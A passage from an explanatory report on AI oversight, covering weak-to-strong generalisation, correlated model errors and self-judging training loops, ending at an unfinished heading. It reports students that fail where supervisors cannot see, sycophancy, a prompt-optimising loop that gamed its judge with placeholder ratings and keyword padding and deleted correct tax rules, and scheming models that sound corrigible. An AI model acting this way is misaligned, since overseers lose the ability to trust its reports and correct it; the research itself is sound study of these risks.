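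A large capability gap between overseer and model can also be divided into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, an older proposal of this kind, as using reward models to help train successively more capable ones. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that a chain of $n$ steps succeeds is the product of the success probabilities of the individual steps.

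Suppose that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, that both game ratings rise one for one with general capability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

| Steps in the chain | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
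| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds a chance of failure, so the best chain here has four steps and still fails two times out of three. If overseers have no advantage over equally capable systems, a single step is best, and it succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. A chain can only extend an advantage that overseers already have at equal capability.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. In a real chain, a model that deceives its overseer at one step becomes the overseer at the next, and it may not try to catch a successor that shares its goals.

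## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate, critique and decomposition are meant to make a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. Researchers can instead train the strong model on those verdicts even though many are wrong. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. The strong model may already understand the task from its earlier training, so imperfect labels can be enough to indicate what the supervisor wants. This doesn't depend on judging an answer being easier than producing one, but the strong model must learn the intended task without also learning the supervisor's mistakes.

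### The experiment and its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They argued that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw out that knowledge. Since superhuman models did not exist, they let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

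1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. Its accuracy on test questions is the weak score. Then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak score to the ceiling that the large model covers with weak labels alone:

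$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the model trained on its labels scores 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50 per cent. The PGR is zero if the model only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

The more accurate of two models can have the lower PGR. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent, to supervise classifiers built on two newer vision models. One reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of 58 per cent. The other reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 42 per cent.

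### The results of 2023

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and the answer comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most successful adjustment |
|---|---|---|
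| Language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small capability gaps | Training through intermediate models, which helped most with large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

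The confidence adjustment adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. It worked well on most of the language questions but was slightly harmful when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. No adjustment worked in every setting, and using intermediate models, for example, made little difference on the language questions and none in reward modelling.

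Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train models to behave well, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. They measured only how accurately the students predicted people's preferences. They did not train anything with the resulting reward models, so the experiment does not show whether the students' judgements would stay reliable when another model is optimised to score well on them.

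These models are now several generations old, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones.

### Which mistakes the student learns

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. Given enough examples, a student that simply fits the labels will learn to give each kind of question the answer the supervisor gives it most often. The result depends on where the supervisor's mistakes fall. If the student could reach 100 per cent with correct labels, three supervisors of equal accuracy have very different effects:

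| The supervisor's mistakes | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels, at random | 100% | 100% |
| Every label on a recognisable 30% of questions | 70% | 0% |
| 60% of labels on a recognisable half of questions, none elsewhere | 50% | −67% |

When the right answer is always the more common label, the supervisor's mistakes cancel out. When the mistakes follow a rule, the student learns the rule. When the supervisor usually makes a particular mistake, the student always makes it, and so does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor therefore has to be right more often than not on every kind of question the student can distinguish, even if its average accuracy is high.

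Burns and colleagues confirmed much of this with artificial mistakes. They first gave the supervisor only some of the internal features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student improved very little on the supervisor. They then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these was much more accurate than the labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy, the student did not reproduce the random mistakes and was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without them.

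One experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" made it trivial for the strong model to copy its supervisor by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence adjustment, it fell from around 80 per cent to about 5 per cent.

In practice, student models have limited training data, which can keep them from learning the supervisor's mistakes. They tend to learn simple patterns first, and the intended task may be simpler for a capable model to learn than the supervisor's many separate mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the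 student began to learn the mistakes.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, note that the same preference for simple patterns is harmful when the supervisor's mistakes also follow a simple pattern. Sycophancy is an example, because "agree with the user" is an easy rule that fits many of the labels. They propose describing the evaluator in each training prompt, including how easily it is swayed, and describing a strict evaluator when the model is in use. On one-digit addition problems with a reward that favoured agreement, the trained model endorsed 22 per cent of users' wrong answers, compared with 48 per cent without the descriptions. The result was unstable, and three of nine training runs failed to escape the bias. The method also requires developers to know the supervisor's bias well enough to describe it.

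Theoretical work agrees that the kind of mistake matters. One line of research, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), relates the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its supervisor after training:

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{disagreement} - \varepsilon)$$

If the remainder $\varepsilon$ is small, a student that disagrees a lot with its supervisor must have improved. But the theory mostly leaves $\varepsilon$ unspecified and often assumes that the student can represent the correct answer, so disagreement alone does not prove improvement.

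*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, for linear models, a student can filter out a supervisor's noise, but the supervisor's blind spots limit how good the student can become. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer, except in a minority group. The student may fail to beat the supervisor, even with unlimited labels, if the size of that group differs between the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels.

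### When student and supervisor err alike

Correlated errors also limit what a student can learn from its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. They could not simply count shared mistakes, because accurate models agree often by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. The basic form of their measure therefore corrects for chance:

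$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91 per cent of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of small supervisors and larger students on 15 language tasks. Students that more closely resembled their supervisors improved less (a correlation of −0.85). Differences in accuracy accounted for much of this, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for them. They caution that this does not establish causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

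The same experiment suggests that the ceiling used in PGR is too low. The supervisors averaged 79.2 per cent, the students trained on their labels 82.5 and the students trained on correct answers 86.3, so the PGR of the averages is 46 per cent. But the supervisors answered some questions correctly that even the students trained on correct answers got wrong, and the students trained on weak labels learned to answer some of these. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining the knowledge of a supervisor and of a student trained on correct answers would reach 89.2 per cent. With that as the ceiling, the students trained on weak labels recovered only 33 per cent of the gap.

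Models also seem to become more similar as they become more capable. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. Its most extreme case was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions, though that sample is too small to establish much.

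All this evidence comes from comparing models with each other. When people supervise a model, it matters whether the model shares their mistakes, which seems likely if it was trained largely on human writing. Goel and colleagues mention earlier work on image classifiers, in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can see

A student's average accuracy can improve while its remaining errors concentrate in the areas its supervisor understands least. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless answers. A second training signal either rewarded the student for leaning towards harmful answers or taught it to be helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless. The researchers compared each student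 with one trained only to prefer harmless answers, to see which answers the conflict had made wrong.

Yang and colleagues focused on cases that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75 per cent. With reward models, these cases made up around 20 per cent or more of the new failures, and more than half in some pairs with the smallest supervisor. The share grew with the capability gap, partly because a stronger model knows more cases that its supervisor does not. But in the pairs they examined, the share of failures grew faster than the set of such cases.

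They call this deception, but there is a simpler explanation that doesn't require the student to work out which questions its supervisor can answer. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels push the student only weakly towards the right answer, so a second goal can easily outweigh them. This would also explain why training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about did not help, since it leaves no labels where the supervisor is unsure. Training through an intermediate model helped somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model could answer some questions that the weak one could not.

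On either explanation, a supervisor who tested the student on familiar cases would miss many of the failures. Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked for warning signs of such failures in four training set-ups (*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, 2026). They counted the strong model's confident errors on cases where the weak model was nearly undecided. Of the statistics they tried, the variance of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with these errors.

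### Measuring success without the answers

Computing PGR requires correct answers, both to grade the supervisor and the student and to train the model that sets the ceiling. If people had those answers, they could train on them and would not need weak labels. So nobody can compute PGR on the tasks the method is meant for. Every reported figure comes from tasks with known answers, including the figures from AI agents that were later assigned to raise PGR.

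Known answers can also influence the method itself. Burns and colleagues often checked results against the correct answers while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. They also found that, on the language questions, using the correct answers to choose when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to choose.

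It might seem possible to detect an improvement by studying how the student and the supervisor disagree. Let $f$ be the correct answer, $g$ the supervisor's label and $s$ the student's answer, all written as numbers. If error is the average squared distance from the correct answer, the student's improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-s)]$$

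Developers can calculate the first two terms on the right without knowing any correct answers, but not the third. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations with identical questions, supervisor's labels and student's answers, but different correct answers. Training raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. The example is artificial, since always answering zero would beat the supervisor in both situations, but it proves that the questions, labels and student's answers are not enough, in general, to determine whether training lowers the error.

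A limited number of correct answers is enough to compare the student's accuracy with the supervisor's. Their accuracy can differ only on questions where they disagree, so experts only need to check a sample of those. If the two disagree on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student is right in 70 per cent of those cases, its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than the supervisor's. For linear students, Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors does not depend on the size of the student's internal representation. This makes checking practical where experts know the answers, but it does not reveal mistakes that the student and supervisor share, and it does not help where the experts are wrong too.

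Researchers can get around the lack of known correct answers by using stand-in tasks, such as the legal questions mentioned earlier. Laypeople label the examples, a strong model trains on their labels, and experts grade the result. The labels would then contain the mistakes of real people instead of those of small language models. Burns and colleagues regard this as an important difference between their experiments and the real problem. Their strong models had never learned to predict the output of small models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Human mistakes may then be as easy to copy as the opinions that Burns and colleagues added to their questions.

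Tasks that experts can check may still be too easy a test. When experts know the answers, the model has probably read similar ones in pre-training, so weak labels only have to bring them out. There may be no such text for a question that nobody can answer reliably. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the newer vision models had learned from images without any labels and the students still recovered 42 to 58 per cent of the gap. But this is only one result, and it used ordinary photographs, which people can label well.

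The mistakes may also differ, because lawyers mostly don't share a layperson's errors about contract law, while the experts on a hard-to-supervise task may all be wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that because developers cannot measure a model's performance on such tasks, they would have to predict how it generalises to them, including when they train research agents on easier ones. A good PGR on legal questions supports such a prediction only if the experts' mistakes on the harder task are no easier for the model to learn than the laypeople's mistakes about law.

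## Self-improvement on value judgements and the growth of a model's own errors

When nobody can label a task reliably, developers could let the model judge its own answers. This has worked on number puzzles and integrals, but whether an answer was honest, kind or safe cannot be determined by calculation.

Suppose someone sends a model the first chapters of a mediocre novel and asks whether to quit their job to finish it. A model that confuses kindness with encouragement will write an encouraging reply. If it then grades that reply for kindness, it will make the same mistake and give full marks. Reasonable people would disagree about how blunt the reply should have been, and the writer might not discover for years that the advice was bad.

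Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive self-improvement, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. In their survey, self-improvement works better with higher-ranked signals, and one typical failure with weak signals is a loop in which the model confirms its own mistakes. How far such a loop goes depends on how repeated training affects the judge's errors.

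### Training on quality plus error

Let $f_t(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ after $t$ rounds, and $s(y)$ the judge's score. Each round of reinforcement learning looks for the new probabilities $f$ with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous model:

$$\sum_y f(y)\,s(y) - \beta \sum_y f(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{f_t(y)}$$

At the optimum, $\log(f/f_t)$ equals $s/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives the update

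$$f_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; f_t(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ means strong training. (In the earlier formula for sycophancy, $\beta$ was the strength of training, so a large value had that effect.)

Now split the score into the answer's true quality $u$ and the judge's error $e$, so that $s = u + e$. The update becomes

$$f_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; f_t(y)\cdot e^{u(y)/\beta}\cdot e^{e(y)/\beta}$$

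The training procedure responds to both factors without separating them. If a flattering reply is one point worse than a frank one but the judge overrates it by 1.5 points, it scores half a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the flattering reply over the frank one then grow by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, in every round. A consistent error compounds, because $T$ rounds with the same judge multiply an answer's original probability by $e^{Te/\beta}$.

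For weak training, two approximations describe what happens to average quality and to a particular flaw. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer has the flaw and 0 if it does not. In one round,

$$\text{change in average quality} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,e)}{\beta}$$

$$\text{change in the flaw's share} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,u) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,e)}{\beta}$$

Both can be positive at once. If answers vary a lot in quality for reasons unrelated to the flaw, the first expression is large and average quality rises. The second depends only on how the flaw correlates with quality and with the judge's mistakes. A flaw can spread even when the judge makes no mistakes in its favour, if it accompanies good work. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training on human preferences can amplify a bias nobody prefers when a model's biased answers are also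 its better ones.

### How one flaw spreads

Suppose a model is trained by rejection sampling, and 1 per cent of its answers initially have some flaw. In each round, the judge accepts 90 per cent of the flawed answers and 60 per cent of the others, and the retrained model reproduces the mix of accepted answers exactly. The odds of the flaw then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, per round. Ten rounds multiply the initial odds of 1 to 99 by $1.5^{10}$, which is about 58, so the flaw ends up in 37 per cent of answers. If the judge instead accepts flawed answers at 0.8 times the rate of the others, ten rounds multiply the odds by 0.11 and the flaw falls to about 0.1 per cent of answers.

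| Ratio of acceptance rates | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.1 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 7.1% | 37% | 97% |

A judge with a ratio of 1.5 for one flaw can still be a good judge overall. Say that 40 per cent of a model's answers are useful and that 1 per cent, useful or not, claim more certainty than the evidence supports. A useful answer is worth one point, and overconfidence costs half a point. The judge accepts useful answers twice as often as useless ones, and overconfident answers 1.5 times as often as the rest. (For instance, it accepts 30 per cent of useless answers without the flaw and 90 per cent of useful answers with it.)

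| Rounds | Useful | Overconfident | Average quality | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 0.40 | 42% |
| 3 | 84% | 3% | 0.83 | 56% |
| 6 | 98% | 10% | 0.93 | 62% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 37% | 0.81 | 71% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 0.51 | 89% |

Average quality more than doubles in the first six rounds, while overconfidence becomes ten times as common. Quality falls from the seventh round on. The judge is the same, but its judging advantage has turned negative because few useless answers are left to remove and selection now mainly favours overconfident answers. The judge's approval rises throughout, so developers who relied on it would not notice the decline. Even after twenty rounds, the model is better on average than it was at the start, so average quality is a poor guide to whether a particular flaw is spreading. That depends on whether the judge accepts answers with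 the flaw more often than answers without it.

### Models that mark their own work

The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues is the best-known attempt to train a model on the scores it gives its own answers. Only the last two of its three rounds used those scores, since the first used examples based on human writing and rankings. The scoring instructions listed relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise as criteria but did not mention honesty or safety.

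Over the two self-judged rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and favoured those from the later rounds. The model's own judging improved slightly, from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent agreement with human rankings. The average length of its answers rose from 1,092 to 2,552. Longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings, and the researchers accept that length may explain part of the gain. Length is a plausible example of a trait that spreads because judges like it, though longer answers can also be better. The researchers did not test whether the model's safety changed.

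They also found that the judge's error can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time under the instructions they chose, but only 26.6 per cent of the time under another five-point scheme from earlier research.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured directly how a model's opinion of its work diverges from the work's quality. They had models translate sentences, criticise the translations and revise them up to ten times, keeping a revision only if the model gave it a better score than the version before. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change came from selection alone. A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba at the start and after the tenth revision, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25.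 The table gives the average number of points by which each model overrated itself:

| Model | First version | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, though they did become more fluent and easier to understand on an automatic measure. One original sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both the student and GPT-4 scored the translation at −11. Two revisions later, the translation still had four rats with diabetes. The student again scored it at −11, but GPT-4 now scored it as perfect.

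Part of this growth would occur even if the models had no preference for their own style. Selecting the highest of several noisy scores also selects for luck. If 32 answers are equally good and the judge's errors are random, the winner's score will be too high by about two standard deviations of the error. Xu and colleagues found such an effect when open models chose the best of several translations. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and the one it chose from 32 by 20.9. Random errors of this kind waste effort, but a model cannot learn to repeat them systematically.

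Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that some of the error is consistent. GPT-4 and Gemini both underrated translations from a separate system when asked to score them. The two models then rewrote the translations in their own words, which lowered the quality, but they treated the new versions as improvements. Newer work also suggests this. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and moved the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing.

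*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared self-improvement on tasks with and without clear criteria. Over up to 20 cycles, Qwen3-8B's quality score rose by 18.3 per cent on programming tasks and 16.8 per cent on school maths, but only by 3.8 per cent on questions that test truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred on the truthfulness questions, and more than half were fabrications. These results fit the idea that self-improvement is weakest and riskiest where checking is hardest, but the paper's reliability is doubtful because it gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

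### Growth without a judge

A bias can also grow when a model merely copies its predecessor. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American political news articles drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model wrote a synthetic version of each article, the next model trained on those versions, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier judged the articles' political leaning. GPT-2 leaned right or centre before this training, and 46.8 per cent of its articles were classified as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7 per cent after training on the balanced articles and peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth synthetic generation, then levelled off.

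That means the odds grew by a factor of about 1.1 per generation. This loop had no judge that could have caused the growth. The researchers had the model write without random sampling, which probably contributed because it can turn a modest tendency into a uniform one. The models' text also deteriorated over the generations, but Wang and colleagues found that the political shift persisted even when they controlled the deterioration.

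Scores on tests of general ability may not fall before such a shift occurs. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap in how models treated men and women when identifying a person's profession from a biography. Over repeated training on synthetic text, the gap generally grew before scores on the MMLU exam fell significantly, and it reached about 14 to 20 points depending on the method. With human-written text, it stayed between roughly 11 and 13 points.

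But copying does not always amplify a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave newer models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote the training examples for its successor, and GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation displayed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later.

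When each successor started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. In a version with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. A belief in luck grew in a run with 24 starting examples but almost vanished by the sixth generation in a run with 26. Ten repetitions of the 24-example run with different random seeds failed to reproduce the growth. Where a trait did grow, the answers usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

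The exception was training on preferences, in which each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and training continued from the predecessor's weights. The belief in luck and a mystical, effusive tone then grew over a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The answers stayed fairly coherent by GPT-4o-mini's scores, though their sentences became very short. When the researchers restarted every round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

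These results fit the update formula. Plain copying favours no answer over another, so the ratio is close to 1 and random variation determines the outcome. Preference training multiplies the odds in the same direction each time. However, Roe and colleagues set that direction by always marking the newer model's answers as better. Their experiment shows how a consistent preference compounds, but not whether a model judging its own answers would have one. They also used small training sets and only 12 test questions per trait.

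### A loop that followed its judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic improvement loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. These loops changed language models' instructions but not their weights. One model proposed new instructions, another judged the results, and the loop kept changes that improved the score.

One loop was meant to make a judge's ratings of code match reference ratings. Some of the reference ratings came from senior engineers, and most came from another model calibrated to them. The optimiser replaced the marking scheme with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose without ratings and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop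 adopted the placeholder, and a person caught the problem when reviewing the results.

In another loop, a judge checked whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, but put too much weight on certain keywords. The optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

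In the case most relevant to value judgements, the standard of right and wrong was itself false, because a software error had labelled some contracts as compliant although human reviewers had found violations. One of these contracts lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the rules about tax compliance from the agent's instructions. In an isolated evaluation, the error would have produced one wrong mark, but in the loop it permanently changed the agent's behaviour. A model that judged its own honesty by a slightly wrong standard could lose correct habits in the same way.

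Over four rounds, Wahi rewrote the code judge's instructions with tighter definitions, caps on the marks for known defects and requests to check its reasoning, but exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent. Agreement rose to 51.9 per cent when the judge had to write its reasons before its mark, with no change to the marking scheme. Wahi now bases the final decision on mechanical checks, such as whether a change breaks the output format or lowers the pass rate. Such checks are of little use on questions of value. Wahi reports no mechanical solution for some failures, including ranking a minor defect above a serious one and rejecting a valid reason because it differs from the expected one.

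This is one practitioner's account, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and most results from single runs. It shows that these failures happen in real use, but not how often they happen.

### Whether good values can correct themselves

By the same arithmetic, a flaw shrinks with each round if the model accepts flawed answers less often than sound ones. This is plausible for many faults. People often recognise an unkind remark, even their own, more reliably than they avoid making one, and a model with a similar advantage in judging could train itself to behave better. Yuan and colleagues raised this possibility for safety. Since their model's judging improved from round to round, they suggested that later versions might catch problems that earlier ones had missed.

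Paul Christiano made a more ambitious argument of this kind in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A system is corrigible, roughly, if it helps the people responsible for it to notice and correct its mistakes and to stay in control. Christiano argues that a system with slightly wrong values would want its successors to share them, so the error would persist. A corrigible system would instead want its successors to serve what its overseers actually prefer. It may misunderstand those preferences, but it knows that its overseers would want it to understand them better.

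Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which a system moves towards the same good outcome. Developers would then only have to get close enough to human values for the system to help with the remaining corrections, rather than specify those values exactly.

In the flaw example, a basin exists if the judge's ratio depends on the model's current state. Suppose a model rejects flawed answers more often than others (a ratio of 0.8) while fewer than 20 per cent of its answers have the flaw, but accepts them more often than others (a ratio of 1.5) above that level. If 10 per cent of its answers have the flaw at the start, the share falls to about 1 per cent in ten rounds. If 30 per cent do, it rises to 96 per cent. Two models trained by the same procedure can therefore end up with very different rates of the flaw, and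 only the one that started at 10 per cent is in Christiano's basin.

Christiano's argument is weakest for a model that marks its own answers without outside contact. Even if a corrigible system aims to serve people's real preferences, it still needs evidence from them about what those preferences are. The argument therefore gives better support to a model that asks for correction.

A second difficulty is that the error may lie in the standard the model uses to judge its own progress. A model might take "what my overseers want" to mean "what my overseers approve of". It would sincerely try to get better at this and would judge that it was succeeding. Christiano could reply that overseers can explain the difference and that a corrigible model would listen. That works if they notice the problem, but a model that is good at winning approval gives them little reason to look for one. Training also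 rewards answers that sound corrigible, which a scheming model could produce too.

### How to tell the two cases apart

The quantity to measure is the ratio in the flaw example, for each flaw that matters and after each round. Researchers would write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have the flaw, have people confirm which is which, and record how often each version of the model accepts them. The odds after $T$ rounds are the original odds times the product of the ratios:

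$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T$$

If the ratio stays above 1, the flaw is spreading, and if it falls below 1 and stays there, the model is correcting itself.

In the early rounds, the flaw's frequency alone can be misleading. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 each round, a 1 per cent flaw rises to 3.5 per cent after five rounds, then falls to 1.1 per cent after ten and continues to shrink. With a constant ratio of 1.3, the flaw would be about as common after five rounds but would reach 12 per cent by the tenth.

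Testing for a basin would require different starting points. Researchers could give copies of a model the same flaw at several strengths, as Roe and colleagues did with their traits, and let each copy judge its own answers. If the flaw faded in every copy, the basin would be wide. If it faded only in the mildest cases, the strength at which it stopped fading would mark the boundary. None of the experiments described above did this with the model as its own judge. Both tests also require someone to recognise the flaw, so they cannot rule out the growth of a flaw that nobody has thought of.

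### What slows the growth

An outside judge helps if it rejects flawed answers often enough. Suppose an answer must pass both the model's own judgement and an independent one. The two ratios then multiply, so to offset a ratio of 1.5 the outside judge must accept flawed answers less than two thirds as often as others. If the outside judge has the same bias as the model, the flaw spreads faster. Two ratios of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, and ten rounds then bring the flaw from 1 per cent to 97. This is a reason to worry about using another language model as the outside judge, since capable models make similar mistakes.

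In the study by Xu and colleagues, models given outside feedback overrated themselves less and showed real improvement. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the rats to four-month-old mice, and the student's score rose from −11 to −1. But the feedback came from a model that could see the reference translation, and no such reference exists for a question of value. Larger models may also need less help. The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after five revisions, while the bias of the two smaller versions kept growing.

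Fresh human data dilutes the flaw. If a share $m$ of each round's training examples comes from people and the rest from the judged answers, a rare flaw grows by a factor of about $(1-m)\,r$ per round, plus whatever the human examples contribute. With a ratio $r$ of 1.5, more than a third of the examples must be human to bring that factor below 1. If 1 per cent of the human examples have the flaw, it levels off in about 41 per cent of the model's answers with 20 per cent human data, and in about 3.5 per cent with 40 per cent human data.

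This helps only if the human data is better than the model's in the relevant respect, and human feedback can itself reward sycophancy. The choice of data matters too. Wang and colleagues' countermeasure, Preservation, worked when training began with politically balanced articles but did not stop the bias from growing when training began with only centrist articles.

Restarting each round from the original model prevents selection from accumulating. With a fixed ratio of 1.5, a flaw that starts at 1 per cent would reach only 1.5 per cent, however many rounds there were. Restarting also stops improvements from accumulating. In the example with overconfident answers, the useful share would rise from 40 to 57 per cent and stay there instead of approaching 100. Restarting protects less if the model's latest version does the judging, because the standard used to judge answers can still drift from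 round to round.

Saturation eventually halts the process, because selection needs answers that differ. On school maths, the gain from self-judging was almost gone after two or three rounds. But saturation does not remove a flaw that has already spread, so if the answers stop varying when 37 per cent of them are overconfident, further self-judging leaves that share unchanged.

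## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

When a model's own judgement lets a flaw spread, someone outside the loop has to find it and work out how to fix it. This is alignment research, and AI systems may come to do much of it themselves. In a March 2022 post in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product for alignment", meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

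### The plan

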